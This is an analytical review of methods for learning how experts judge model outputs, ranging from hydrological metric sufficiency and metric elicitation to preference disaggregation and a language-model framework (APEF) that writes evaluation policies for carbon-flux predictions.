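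Gauch and colleagues also looked at triangles, in which participants compared A with B, B with C, and C with A on the same river, period and task. If the two kinds of tie count as one answer, a triangle has 27 possible outcomes, of which 13 are consistent with some ranking. Random answers would therefore be consistent 48% of the time. The participants' answers were consistent in 1,658 of 2,507 triangles (66%).

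This is weaker evidence against a single ordering than it may appear. Different people could have supplied the three answers, so a triangle can be inconsistent even if each person is consistent. Only two of the 14 inconsistent outcomes are circular preferences. Six others have two ties and one winner, which we'd expect if two differences were too small to notice separately but noticeable when added together.

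### The sufficiency test

To find out which metrics best predicted the ratings, Gauch and colleagues calculated 14 metrics for both simulations in each comparison. These included NSE, KGE, both metrics computed on the logarithm of the flow, RMSE, correlation, errors in the highest and lowest flows, and peak timing. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the participant's choice from these metrics.

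KGE was the most useful metric for predicting judgements of overall and high flow, and log NSE for low flow. A metric designed to measure error in the lowest 30% of flows contributed little, even when participants were judging low flow. These importance scores are somewhat hard to interpret, because importance can be split between metrics that overlap. For example, NSE and RMSE always rank two simulations in the same order, so the forest can often use either. Still, the small contribution of the dedicated low-flow metric suggests that hydrologists could improve on it, as the authors acknowledge. A metric that helps predict judgements can also be a poor choice for tuning a model, since log NSE had the largest overall error when Wagener and colleagues used it for tuning.

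For the test of sufficiency itself, the researchers compared two predictors:

1. A random forest received the 14 metrics for each simulation and the task, but never saw a hydrograph.
2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a series day by day, received the observed curve, the two simulated curves and the task, but no metrics.
3. They trained each predictor on four-fifths of the ratings, setting some aside for validation, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They did this five times so that every rating served once as a test.

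All 14 metrics can be calculated from the curves, so the network had at least as much information as the forest. If the curves held something else that influenced the participants, such as an odd shape that no metric measures, the network should have scored higher. But the forest predicted 51% of the answers correctly and the network 50%. Gauch and colleagues conclude that the curves contain no further consistent information about experts' preferences.

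An accuracy of 51% compares with 34% for always giving the most common of the four possible answers, which made up 956.4 of the 2,802.8 ratings in an average test set. Ties made up another 37%, and both predictors were bad at recognising them. The forest recognised only 4% of the "equally good" ratings and 27% of the "equally bad" ones. When a participant named a winner, the forest predicted the same one about 70% of the time, and the network 69%. The metrics therefore contain a good deal of what the participants were responding to.

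### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument assumes that the network would have found an extra pattern if there had been one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on a similar test, states the relevant principle: with the best possible predictors, extra information never makes predictions worse. Here the network had more information than the forest but did slightly worse, so unless the difference is due to chance, the network was not the best possible predictor. Gauch and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that it had to learn more complex calculations from the same number of ratings, but this also weakens their conclusion. Two years of daily values for three curves come to about 2,190 numbers per comparison, while the forest received 28 numbers that hydrologists had spent decades refining. With about 11,000 noisy ratings, the network may have needed most of its data just to learn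 the equivalent of KGE.

The researchers tried three other kinds of network, which did slightly worse, so the choice of design probably doesn't explain why the network failed to beat the forest. A more direct check would be to simulate judges who follow a rule that the 14 metrics don't capture, with answers as noisy as the real ones, and see whether the network can learn the rule from the same number of ratings. If it couldn't, its result on the real ratings would be weak evidence that the metrics already contain the experts' judgement.

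Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal information. Two predictors can each get half the answers right without getting the same half right. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem in *Conditional probing*, which concerns what language models represent internally. They imagine a representation that contains only the parts of speech one can't guess from the word itself. Because few words are ambiguous, this representation alone would predict parts of speech less accurately than the word would, even though all of its information would be missing from the word.

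Their solution is to train one predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the new input, then compare the two. In one of their experiments, the second layer of the language model ELMo seemed to carry less information about parts of speech than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20). Once they gave both predictors the word-level information, the gap narrowed to 0.02 bits (0.20 for the second layer against 0.22 for the first).

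For hydrographs, the equivalent test would compare a model given only the metrics with one given both the metrics and the curves. Gauch and colleagues report no combined model. It might do slightly better, since the network recognised more of the "equally good" ratings than the forest (7% against 4%) but fewer of the "equally bad" ones (22% against 27%). The ratings and code are available in *Data and Code* (2023), so anyone could try it.

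Disagreement among the participants makes it harder to detect any pattern in their judgements that the metrics miss. Suppose such a pattern changes the most popular answer in one comparison out of 20, and predicting that answer correctly matches half the participants instead of a quarter. A network that learned the pattern perfectly would gain only 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percentage points, in accuracy. It could easily lose that much elsewhere because it has to read raw curves. Yet an expert might consider that one comparison in 20 very important if it involved a model that simulates a flood that did not happen.

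It is also unclear how much room for improvement there was. The highest possible accuracy is the average share of experts who give the most popular answer to each comparison, which is hard to estimate from only a few answers per comparison. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, faced the same difficulty with emotion labels from about three annotators per text. Estimates of the unavoidable share of a classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible, depending on the method. A rule can also score higher than the agreement between annotators, because it can give the most popular answer every time and individual people don't. So the forest may not have reached the limit, even though its 51% equals the panel's 51%. Gauch and colleagues warn that the two figures are not fully comparable because they come from different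 sets of comparisons.

Some of the disagreement may have come from consistent differences between experts rather than noise. Neither predictor had information about who gave each rating. If one hydrologist always cares most about peaks and another about total volume, each is predictable, but a predictor without their identities will get some of their answers wrong. The variety of best-matching metrics in Crochemore and colleagues' survey suggests that such differences exist. The 2023 study's title refers to "typical" preferences, and the study's result applies only to those.

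The result may also depend on what participants could see. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide showing two years of daily flow, each day gets little more than one pixel, so a peak that arrives a day late would look almost right. That delay could matter a great deal to someone operating a flood gate. Crochemore and colleagues showed their experts one to five months at a time, which makes timing errors much easier to see. Participants in the 2023 study also judged which curve matched the observations better, not which model they would trust for a particular decision. The metrics already measure something close to that match, so the task probably favoured them.

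Many experts still doubt that metrics are enough. In a public comment on the study by Wagener and colleagues in November 2025, the hydrologist Keith Beven complained that metrics calculated over a whole record hide "glaring visual issues", for example when a catchment is wetting up at the end of summer. An error confined to those few weeks would hardly change a two-year KGE. Perhaps the participants in the 2023 study seldom noticed such errors, or perhaps they noticed them but the network had too few examples to learn from. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that standard metrics in ecology often miss patterns over time that matter to ecological processes.

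The evidence that the existing metrics capture the experts' judgement is therefore limited. It covers 13 models from one region, all serious attempts to reproduce the observed flow, and many of the random pairings set a strong model against a weak one. The evidence makes it unlikely that these participants shared a strong and frequent preference that all 14 metrics miss, but a preference that is rare, or that only some experts have, could easily have gone undetected.

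### Existing metrics, learned weights

Gauch and colleagues recommend that hydrologists rely more on metrics and keep visual inspection mainly as a "sanity check". But they stress using several metrics together, and agree with Crochemore and colleagues that no single metric is enough. They also allow for new metrics, including ones that measure things people can barely see but that matter in practice.

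Their random forest is itself a learned criterion, because it learned from thousands of human comparisons how to combine the fixed metrics. The researchers could not have learned from the 14 metrics alone that log NSE deserves more attention than the dedicated low-flow metric when people judge low flows. The study therefore supports using existing metrics as inputs to a learned criterion, but it does not support using KGE alone or averaging all 14. Even if metric sufficiency is true, a weaker form of the first premise still holds, because every individual metric leaves out something that experts consider.

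However, the forest is an awkward criterion. It predicts the winner of a pair without scoring either simulation, so ranking several models would mean running every pair through it and counting wins. Its many branching trees are also hard for a hydrologist to read or dispute. If the metrics do contain nearly all of the experts' judgement, a short formula with one weight per metric might work almost as well, and fitting those few weights should take far fewer than 11,000 ratings.

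## Finding the weights of a metric whose form is known

If experts judge by measures that already exist, learning their criterion means finding a weight for each measure. This can take a few dozen well-chosen questions instead of thousands. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach metric elicitation. In its example, a doctor who wants a program to detect cancer knows that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm, but can't say how many times worse. Metric elicitation works out that number from the doctor's choices between pairs of programs.

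### Two kinds of error and one angle

A program that sorts cases into classes is a classifier. With two classes, its confusion matrix gives the share of all patients with each of four outcomes:

| | Classifier predicts cancer | Classifier predicts no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has cancer | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Patient has no cancer | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

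If ζ is the share of patients who have cancer, TP and FN add up to ζ, while FP and TN add up to 1 − ζ. TP and TN therefore determine the whole matrix, and a linear metric needs only two weights:

score = m₁TP + m₀TN

Here m₁ is the value of catching a cancer instead of missing it, and m₀ is the value of clearing a healthy patient instead of raising a false alarm. Doubling both weights doesn't change how the metric ranks classifiers, so only their ratio matters. Hiranandani and colleagues write it as a single angle θ, with m₁ = cos θ and m₀ = sin θ. At 45° the weights are equal, and the metric ranks classifiers by ordinary accuracy. Weights in the proportion 0.8 to 0.2 give an angle of 14° and make a missed cancer four times as bad as a false alarm.

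Not every combination of TP and TN is possible, because some patients with cancer look healthy and some healthy patients look ill. The possible combinations form a region with a curved edge. The region has no dents, because using one classifier for a random share of patients and another for the rest can give any point on the line between the two classifiers' points. The classifiers on the upper edge estimate each patient's probability of cancer and predict cancer if it reaches some threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

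The best threshold depends only on the weights. For a patient with probability p of cancer, predicting cancer scores 0.8p on average and predicting no cancer scores 0.2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.2, so a doctor with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 does best with a threshold of 0.2. For weights m₁ and m₀, the best threshold is m₀/(m₁ + m₀), so finding the threshold the doctor prefers also reveals the weights.

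### Searching for the threshold

Suppose patients' probabilities of cancer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A classifier with threshold t then has TP = (1 − t²)/2 and TN = t − t²/2, and the doctor's weights give it a score of 0.42 − 0.5(t − 0.2)². The doctor doesn't know this formula but answers as it implies. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, set out the search in terms of thresholds:

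1. Divide the range of possible thresholds into four equal parts, which gives five thresholds.
2. Show the doctor the confusion matrices for neighbouring thresholds, two at a time, and ask which is better.
3. Keep the half of the range around the preferred threshold. The score rises to a single peak and then falls, so the peak must be there.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance, then take its midpoint.

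| Round | Thresholds compared | Preferred | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.188, 0.25, 0.313, 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.156, 0.188, 0.219, 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156, 0.172, 0.188, 0.203, 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

The midpoint is 0.203, so the recovered weights are 0.797 and 0.203.

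Each answer limits the ratio of the weights. In the first round, a threshold of 0.25 catches 94 more cancers per 1,000 patients than a threshold of 0.5, but raises 156 more false alarms. A doctor who prefers 0.25 must think a missed cancer is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0 would catch another 31 cancers but raise another 219 false alarms, so a doctor who prefers 0.25 to 0 must think a missed cancer is at most 7 times as bad.

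Every round halves the range, so five rounds narrow it to 1/32 of its original width and ten rounds to about 1/1,000. The number of questions therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate.

### What noise does

The theory assumes that the doctor may answer wrongly when two classifiers' scores differ by less than some fixed amount, called the noise, and otherwise answers correctly. Hiranandani and colleagues show that the error in the weights then has two parts, one proportional to the search tolerance and the other to the square root of the noise. Asking more questions reduces only the first part.

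The square root arises because the score is nearly flat around its peak. In the example, every threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 scores within 0.005 of the best. A doctor who can't perceive differences that small could end up with a ratio anywhere from about 2.3 to 9, instead of 4. To halve the range of thresholds, the doctor would have to perceive differences a quarter as large.

People also make mistakes on easy questions, which the theory assumes they don't. If the doctor mistakenly prefers 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, the search keeps the range from 0.25 to 0.75 and never returns to 0.2. Even with perfect answers from then on, it ends at 0.27, a ratio of 2.8. Logistic regression would fit the weights to all the answers at once, so later answers could outweigh the mistake.

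The search is also less accurate when there are few cases. Hiranandani and colleagues tested it on real data, with a program answering according to known weights. On 569 breast cancer cases, the search missed the true angle by more than 0.02 radians (about 1°) for 79% of the 28 metrics they tried. It missed by more than 0.11 radians (about 6°) for 7% of them under one setting of the risk model and 43% under another. On a dataset of 19,020 cases, the figures for misses above 6° were 0% and 7%. With few cases, the edge of the achievable region has steps, and the search can get stuck on one.

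### Ten people and fifteen fresh questions

Ali and colleagues built a website that runs the search and tried it with ten people aged 25 to 28, all with graduate-level education. Five reported no knowledge of healthcare. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) gives a longer account of the study. Participants chose between pairs of cancer classifiers, each shown as a flow chart and a bar chart of outcomes per 100 patients. After the search finished, the website showed them 15 random pairs without indicating that anything had changed. The researchers then counted how often participants chose the classifier that their recovered metric ranked higher.

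| Weight on TN | Weight on TP | Missed cancer, in false alarms | Participants | Agreement on 15 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 0.859 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 0.672 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 0.641 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

Average agreement was 91%, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline to compare it with. The way the test pairs were chosen suggests that a baseline would also have done well. According to Hiranandani, the random pairs came from a circle in the middle of the achievable region. In about half of such pairs, one classifier has both more true positives and more true negatives, so any positive weights would favour it. If someone's true weights are 0.859 and 0.141, ordinary accuracy would match their choice in about 80% of pairs, and a rule based only on missed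 cancers would match it in about 95%. Agreement of 91% is therefore decent evidence that people answered sensibly, but weak evidence that the search found the right weights. Pairs with a close trade-off would have tested the weights better.

The recovered ratios are also imprecise because the search stops when the threshold range is 1/32 wide. For the two people in the top row, the ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 63. The differences between the top and bottom rows are too large to be explained by this imprecision. Either these people value the errors differently, like the clusters of participants with different preferred metrics in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), or some of them made a mistake early in the search.

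In interviews afterwards, every participant said missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found comparing two confusion matrices easier than naming a number, which supports the idea behind the method. Still, the comparisons were hard when one classifier had fewer missed cancers and the other fewer false alarms, or when the numbers were close. Most participants said they had chosen the system that missed fewer cancers, and only some had weighed that against false alarms.

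The display also caused problems. Some participants took "labelled as high risk" to mean that the patient really had cancer. After a few rounds, participants tended to ignore the bar charts, and some looked only at the two kinds of error. Several wanted more information, such as the share of cancer patients the classifier missed, the stage of the cancer, or how a false alarm would affect a patient. The study had only ten participants, and no practising doctors are mentioned among them, so it mainly shows that the procedure can run with real users.

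### More complicated metrics

Some common metrics are ratios, such as the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). For these, Hiranandani and colleagues search for the classifiers the doctor considers best and worst, then look for a formula that fits both. Hiranandani extends the method to more than two classes and to fairness metrics, which penalise a classifier for treating groups of people differently. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) handles metrics with squared terms by treating the metric as linear over a short distance and repeating the linear search in several places.

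Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, add monetary cost, speed and other properties that a confusion matrix leaves out to the metric. They recovered the weights almost exactly, but from simulated answers without noise. Four weights took 120 questions and six took 200, because each weight after the first needs its own search of ten rounds, with four questions per round. That many questions is a lot for a person who already finds the trade-offs difficult.

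### Value functions from ranked examples

Decision analysts were inferring people's values from their overall judgements long before metric elicitation. Hüllermeier and Słowiński trace the approach to UTA, a method that Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982. The name stands for "additive utilities" in French, and *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) calls the wider approach preference disaggregation. The person compares a few familiar options, and the method looks for a value function of the form

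U(a) = u₁(g₁(a)) + u₂(g₂(a)) + … + uₙ(gₙ(a))

where gᵢ(a) is option a's result on criterion i and uᵢ turns that result into value. Each uᵢ is a line that can bend at certain points but never slopes downwards. The first improvement in peak timing can therefore be worth more than the last, which a fixed weight doesn't allow. Preferring a to b gives the inequality U(a) > U(b), and a tie gives an equation. A standard technique called linear programming then finds the function that violates these conditions least.

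Many functions may fit the same judgements equally well. Suppose experts score forecasts from 0 to 1 on timing and on height, and the value of a forecast is w × timing + (1 − w) × height. An expert prefers a forecast that is 0.4 better on timing and 0.3 worse on height, so w must be above 0.43. The same expert rejects one that is 0.4 better on timing and 0.5 worse on height, so w must be below 0.56. For any weight in between, gaining 0.3 on timing is worth losing 0.2 on height. But whether gaining 0.6 on timing is worth losing 0.6 on height depends on whether w is above 0.5, which the expert's choices don't determine.

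UTA picks one of the functions that fit the experts' answers, whereas robust ordinal regression, which Greco and colleagues introduced in 2008, keeps all of them. It calls a preference "necessary" if it holds under every function that fits and "possible" if it holds under at least one. This is a useful safeguard because it shows which preferences the experts' answers don't determine.

A necessary preference can still be wrong. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried a similar approach on 80 people's evaluations of language-model outputs, using up to eight earlier comparisons from each person to limit the possible weights. On 4,847 new comparisons, this settled only 110 more than the simple rule of choosing an output that was better on some criteria and worse on none. The evaluator had a preference in 106 of those 110, and the approach got 16 of them (15%) wrong, compared with 0.7% for the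 simple rule. Either the evaluators' answers were noisy or the evaluators did not apply the same weights each time.

Later methods change the form of the function or the questions asked. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) replaces the bent lines with smooth curves, while *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) also selects which criteria to include. *A Mathematical Programming-Based Approach to Determining Objective Functions* (Yoshizumi, 2015) adds experts' judgements of which of two differences is larger. This gets more information from each expert, and in Yoshizumi's test the method found better weights than machine-learning algorithms did.

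Metric elicitation assumes that the doctor already has a metric in mind. Many decision analysts, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain, instead think people form their preferences during the process, partly by seeing what their answers imply. If no value function fits the answers, the analyst may invite the person to change one. The revised answers may well lead to a more considered rule, but their consistency is poor evidence for the third premise, that a single ordering lay behind the answers from the start.

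### Fifty comparisons of map designs

In *Objective Function Designing Led by User Preferences Acquisition*, Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012) learned weights for judging how well building outlines had been simplified for a 1:25,000 map, and tested the weights on new cases. Each result was scored from 0 to 100 on six measures: whether the building was large enough, free of tiny details and properly square at the corners, and how well it kept its convexity, elongation and orientation. One expert compared 50 pairs of results, and a program searched for the weights that best reproduced the expert's choices. Where one set of weights didn't fit, the program split the cases into groups and gave each group its own weights.

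The learned rule disagreed with the expert on 5 of the 50 pairs and on 5 of 50 new pairs from a different area, so there is no sign that it had memorised the first set. But with only 50 new pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, and the rule may suit only this expert.

The rule can lower a building's overall score when its convexity improves. It uses different weights for convexity scores below 83, between 83 and 93, and above 93, and squareness has a weight of 9/28 in the first range but only 1/28 in the second. A building that scores 100 on squareness, 82 on convexity and 50 on everything else gets 73 overall. If its convexity rises to 83, its overall score drops to 60. The expert presumably didn't intend this, and 50 comparisons were too few to reveal it.

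### What a weighted sum gets wrong

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) allows complicated rules, assuming only that raising a score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Its method learns from ratings instead of pairs. Each evaluator scores an item on several criteria and also gives it an overall score, and the method learns how the overall score depends on the criterion scores. It fits a flexible rule with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum, and sets the size of the penalty by checking predictions on held-out data.

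They object that weighted sums can misrepresent which criteria matter. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 1 if it is both sound and novel, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. The data contain 30 papers that are only sound, 10 that are only novel and 10 that are both. The best-fitting weighted sum without a constant term gives soundness a weight of 1/7 and novelty a weight of 3/7. Novelty seems three times as important only because fewer papers were just novel than just sound. With other data, a weighted sum can reverse the true order of importance.

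A weighted sum can also rank items wrongly. Someone may care more about soundness when comparing weak papers and more about novelty when comparing strong ones, but a weighted sum uses the same weights for every comparison. Kitch and Shah prove that in the worst case a fixed fraction of all pairs is ranked in the wrong order, however much data there is. Their proof also covers sums that apply a separate curve to each criterion before adding, so the result applies to UTA's value functions too.

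Real evaluators seem to depart from weighted sums. In 75,859 reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, one extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the reviewer gave the other criteria 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when the reviewer gave them 3 or 4. The weighted sum predicted new ratings worse than every more flexible version Kitch and Shah tried.

On hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, the flexible rule reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by only 8% to 12%, because most of that error was disagreement between reviewers. It removed 54% to 69% of the error that a better rule could remove. Kitch and Shah suggest that linear regression may be good enough for predicting noisy ratings, while a flexible rule is more worthwhile for learning what evaluators value.

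This flexibility requires a lot of data, however. With six criteria, halving the guaranteed limit on the method's error takes roughly 64 times as many ratings. The Tripadvisor datasets had about 200,000 reviews or more. For a panel of experts who provide a few hundred comparisons, a weighted sum is probably better, as long as nobody reads too much into the individual weights.

### Measures that nobody listed

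All these methods, linear or flexible, can only combine measures that someone has already listed. In the five-day flood example, RMSE and KGE are the same for a peak one day late and a peak two days early, so no weighting of the two can rank the first higher, even if every expert prefers it.

Taillandier and Gaffuri checked for such gaps before estimating any weights. Their program showed the expert pairs of maps with the same values on all six measures. If the expert still preferred one, the list of measures was incomplete. This happened, and they attribute several of the rule's errors to missing measures. The same check would be an easy way to test whether a set of hydrological metrics is sufficient, since it needs only pairs of simulations with nearly equal metrics and some repeated questions to rule out chance.

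Without such a check, a missing measure can distort the weights of the others. The participants who asked about the stage of the cancer had noticed a missing measure, because a confusion matrix counts a missed early tumour and a missed advanced one as the same error. A doctor who thinks one is much worse than the other has to answer with some average in mind, and the recovered weight would then be wrong for a hospital with a different mix of stages. Fixing this would require adding the stage to the list of measures, because more comparisons of the same matrices would still leave it out.

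## Extracting a written evaluation policy from expert comparisons

Methods that fit weights can only combine measures someone has already listed, but a language model can suggest new ones. In May 2025 Cheng and colleagues presented the Adaptive Policy Evaluation Framework (APEF), which uses a language model to turn experts' pairwise judgements into an evaluation policy. The policy is a written rule that contains a list of measures, a formula and a number of points for each, and a method for choosing between two candidates. Each candidate is a curve covering a year on farmland, showing either gross primary production (GPP), the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis, or carbon dioxide flux, the net exchange of the gas between land and air.

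### Adjusting weights one pair at a time

APEF starts from a rough score, the base metric. It divides the year into seasons so that it can treat the peak growing period separately. It then compares a prediction with the observations on three things: the peak period, the slope and curvature of the curve, and its amplitude. Each has a weight. The weights add up to 1 and none may fall below 0.1, so none can exceed 0.8. A language model (OpenAI's o3-mini in the experiments) adjusts them as follows:

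1. APEF takes a pair of predictions that experts have compared and scores both with the current weights.
2. It gives the language model the observations, both predictions, their scores, the weights and a record of earlier attempts, and states which prediction should score higher.
3. The model suggests new weights and gives its reasoning. A limit on the size of each change stops one pair from moving the weights too far.
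4. APEF ranks all the training predictions with the new weights, calculates the Spearman correlation with the experts' ranking, and adds the result to the record.

Suppose prediction A scores 0.9 for peak, 0.5 for slope and 0.6 for amplitude, while B scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. With equal weights, B leads 0.73 to 0.67. If the experts prefer A, the model might raise the peak weight to 0.5 and lower the other two to 0.25 each. A then leads 0.725 to 0.70.

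Ordinary optimisation can also adjust the weights, and presumably does so in a version of APEF labelled "Gradient" in an appendix. In one test, this version reached correlations of 0.439 and 0.337, against 0.452 and 0.300 for the standard version, so the language model seems to have no clear advantage at this step.

To score two variables together, APEF averages their base scores and multiplies the result by a factor that measures how closely the predicted correlation between them matches the observed one. If observed GPP and carbon dioxide flux have a rank correlation of −0.8 and the predicted curves have −0.5, the factor is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. This lowers the score of a model that gets each curve roughly right but the relationship between them wrong.

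### From weights to a policy

After ten rounds of weight adjustment, APEF runs ten more in which the language model also writes and revises a policy. The policy has four parts:

- the measures, each with a name and an interpretation
- a formula for each measure
- points for each measure, which add up to 10
- a decision rule, which combines the points and says what to do about ties

The model can add measures beyond the three parts of the base metric. In a test that emphasised the peak, it added a measure of how long the peak period lasts, calculated as one minus the difference between the predicted and observed lengths, divided by the observed length. When it learned from experts, it added the share of time steps on which a prediction is off by more than 1.0. Reweighting the base metric could not have produced that measure, though a statistician could easily have listed it in advance.

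Each revision may add or remove at most one measure. APEF first tries a new measure alone on the training pairs and keeps it only if it matches the experts' choices on a substantial portion of those pairs. It then tests the whole revised policy several times on a separate validation set and accepts the revision only if the correlation with the experts' ranking improves in 70% of the runs.

This precaution is sensible but weak when the validation set has only five predictions, as it did in the expert test. The first policy passes with any positive correlation. Of the 120 orders of five items, 57 correlate positively with any given ranking, so a random policy would pass nearly half the time.

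Cheng and colleagues explain that the language model may reach different verdicts in repeated runs with the same policy, even though the policy specifies every calculation. The model is evidently applying the formulas itself, whereas a program would give the same answer every time. The policy an expert reads therefore does not fully determine the verdict.

### One published policy, applied to the late peak

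Cheng and colleagues print a policy for judging GPP and carbon dioxide flux together. It has four measures:

- **Peak timing (2 points):** 1 for the right day, 0.5 for one day out, and 0 for two or more days out.
- **Derivative consistency (2.5 points):** the correlation r between the predicted and observed changes from one day to the next, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as (r + 1)/2.
- **Peak height (1 point):** one minus the error in the peak's height, divided by the observed height, with a minimum of 0.
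- **Overall correlation (4.5 points):** the correlation between the full curves, rescaled in the same way.

The policy averages each measure over the two variables, multiplies the average by the measure's points, adds up the results and divides by 10. A candidate that leads by more than 0.01 wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the higher overall correlation wins, and if those are equal, the one with the higher derivative consistency. If the candidates are still tied, the policy picks Model 1, so it slightly favours whichever candidate comes first.

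The five-day flood example shows how this works with one variable instead of two. The observed peak of 10 comes on day three. Model A predicts the same peak on day four, and Model B predicts 2 every day.

| Measure | Points available | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak timing | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Derivative consistency | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Peak height | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Overall correlation | 4.5 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
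| Total | 10 | 4.31 | 3.70 |

A wins 0.43 to 0.37, which matches the preference of the forecaster who wanted to know that a peak was coming. The policy gives 3.94 points to a peak of the right height that comes two days early, so it can distinguish two errors that RMSE and KGE score equally.

But B's score depends on details the policy doesn't specify. B is a flat line, so it has no single highest day, and its correlation with anything is undefined. In the table, B's peak is the first day and undefined correlations count as zero. If the language model chose day three as the peak instead, B would gain two points and win.

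The number of points assigned to a measure isn't a reliable guide to its influence either. Overall correlation carries the most points, but raising a candidate's correlation from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 0.34 points, while moving its peak from two days off to the correct day adds 2 points. Among fairly good models, peak timing may therefore decide more comparisons than correlation, even though correlation carries more than twice as many points.

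### Recovering a known rule

Cheng and colleagues first tested whether APEF could learn a rule they already knew. They took the 2005 observations from US-Bo1, a site in the American corn and soybean region, and distorted them in four ways to make 20 artificial predictions. They ranked these with the base metric, giving one of its three parts a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. They trained APEF on ten of the predictions, validated it on five and tested it on the other five.

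When the target emphasised the peak, the policy's ranking had a correlation with the target of 0.452 for carbon dioxide and 0.300 for GPP. NSE was close behind at 0.407 and 0.297, while RMSE reached 0.067 and 0.139. Across all nine cases, which covered three sets of weights for each variable alone and both together, the policy's correlations ranged from 0.300 to 0.770. In three cases they equalled those of mean absolute error to three decimal places, which is less surprising because one of the policies awarded points for RMSE and mean absolute error.

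These results seem low, because the target came from the base metric and the right weights would have given a correlation of 1. APEF started with a formula of the correct form, but its final policy reproduced the ranking only partly. Either the weight search didn't find the right weights, or translating them into a policy lost much of what the search had found.

The base metric's printed equation also has a problem. It appears to add a similarity, which rises as a prediction improves, to a distance, which falls, so a worse prediction could get a better score. The mistake is probably only in the printed version, because mean absolute error agreed positively with the target ranking in all nine cases, which would be unlikely if the target rewarded large errors. Anyone repeating the test would need to check the code, because the base metric produced the targets.

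### Learning from three experts

For the main test, three experts independently compared pairs of the same artificial predictions, and Cheng and colleagues used majority votes to turn their answers into a ranking. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69 for GPP, 0.58 for carbon dioxide and 0.63 for the two together. If the experts chose between two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.58 means pairs of experts agreed about 79% of the time. All three kappas are much higher than the roughly 0.2 for the hydrologists in the study by Gauch and colleagues, though those participants had four possible answers and compared real models.

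One comparison method, *TILDE-Q* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022), is a measure for training forecasting models that accounts for the shape of a curve as well as the error at each point, and is meant to tolerate some differences in level and timing. Another, PRP-Rank, uses a language model to compare predictions two at a time, without learning from the experts' choices. The table gives each method's Spearman correlation with the experts' ranking.

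| | GPP | Carbon dioxide | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.417 |
| Language model comparing pairs | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.383 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.713 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| TILDE-Q | 0.713 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| RMSE | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.117 |
| R-squared | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| NSE | 0.217 | 0.367 | 0.283 |

The learned policy has the highest correlation in every column. Its advantage over RMSE is very large for carbon dioxide and small for GPP, where the familiar metrics already did well. No method did well on the task that combines both variables, which is perhaps the most realistic of the three.

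NSE should rank these predictions exactly as R-squared and RMSE do, yet its correlations for the single variables are quite different from theirs. Cheng and colleagues must have calculated at least one of these metrics in an unusual way. For example, swapping the predictions and observations in the formula could have this effect, because the denominator would then differ between candidates.

TILDE-Q has exactly the same correlations as mean absolute error, although it is meant to detect differences that average error misses. The artificial predictions may not have differed in those ways, or the settings may have made TILDE-Q behave like an average error. Either way, the test provides little evidence about whether a good shape-based metric could match the learned policy.

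### What five candidates can show

With only five candidates, a correlation as high as 0.785 can easily arise by chance. Lane works through the five-item case in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*. Five items have 120 possible orders, of which one gives a correlation of 1 and four give 0.9. A random ranking therefore reaches 0.9 or more 4.2% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit if only positive agreement counts. A two-sided test also counts equally strong negative agreement, which doubles the figure to about 8%, so only a perfect correlation would pass. Eight of the 120 orders, or one in 15, give a correlation of 0.8 or more. On a single test of five candidates, none of the published results would be enough to rule out chance.

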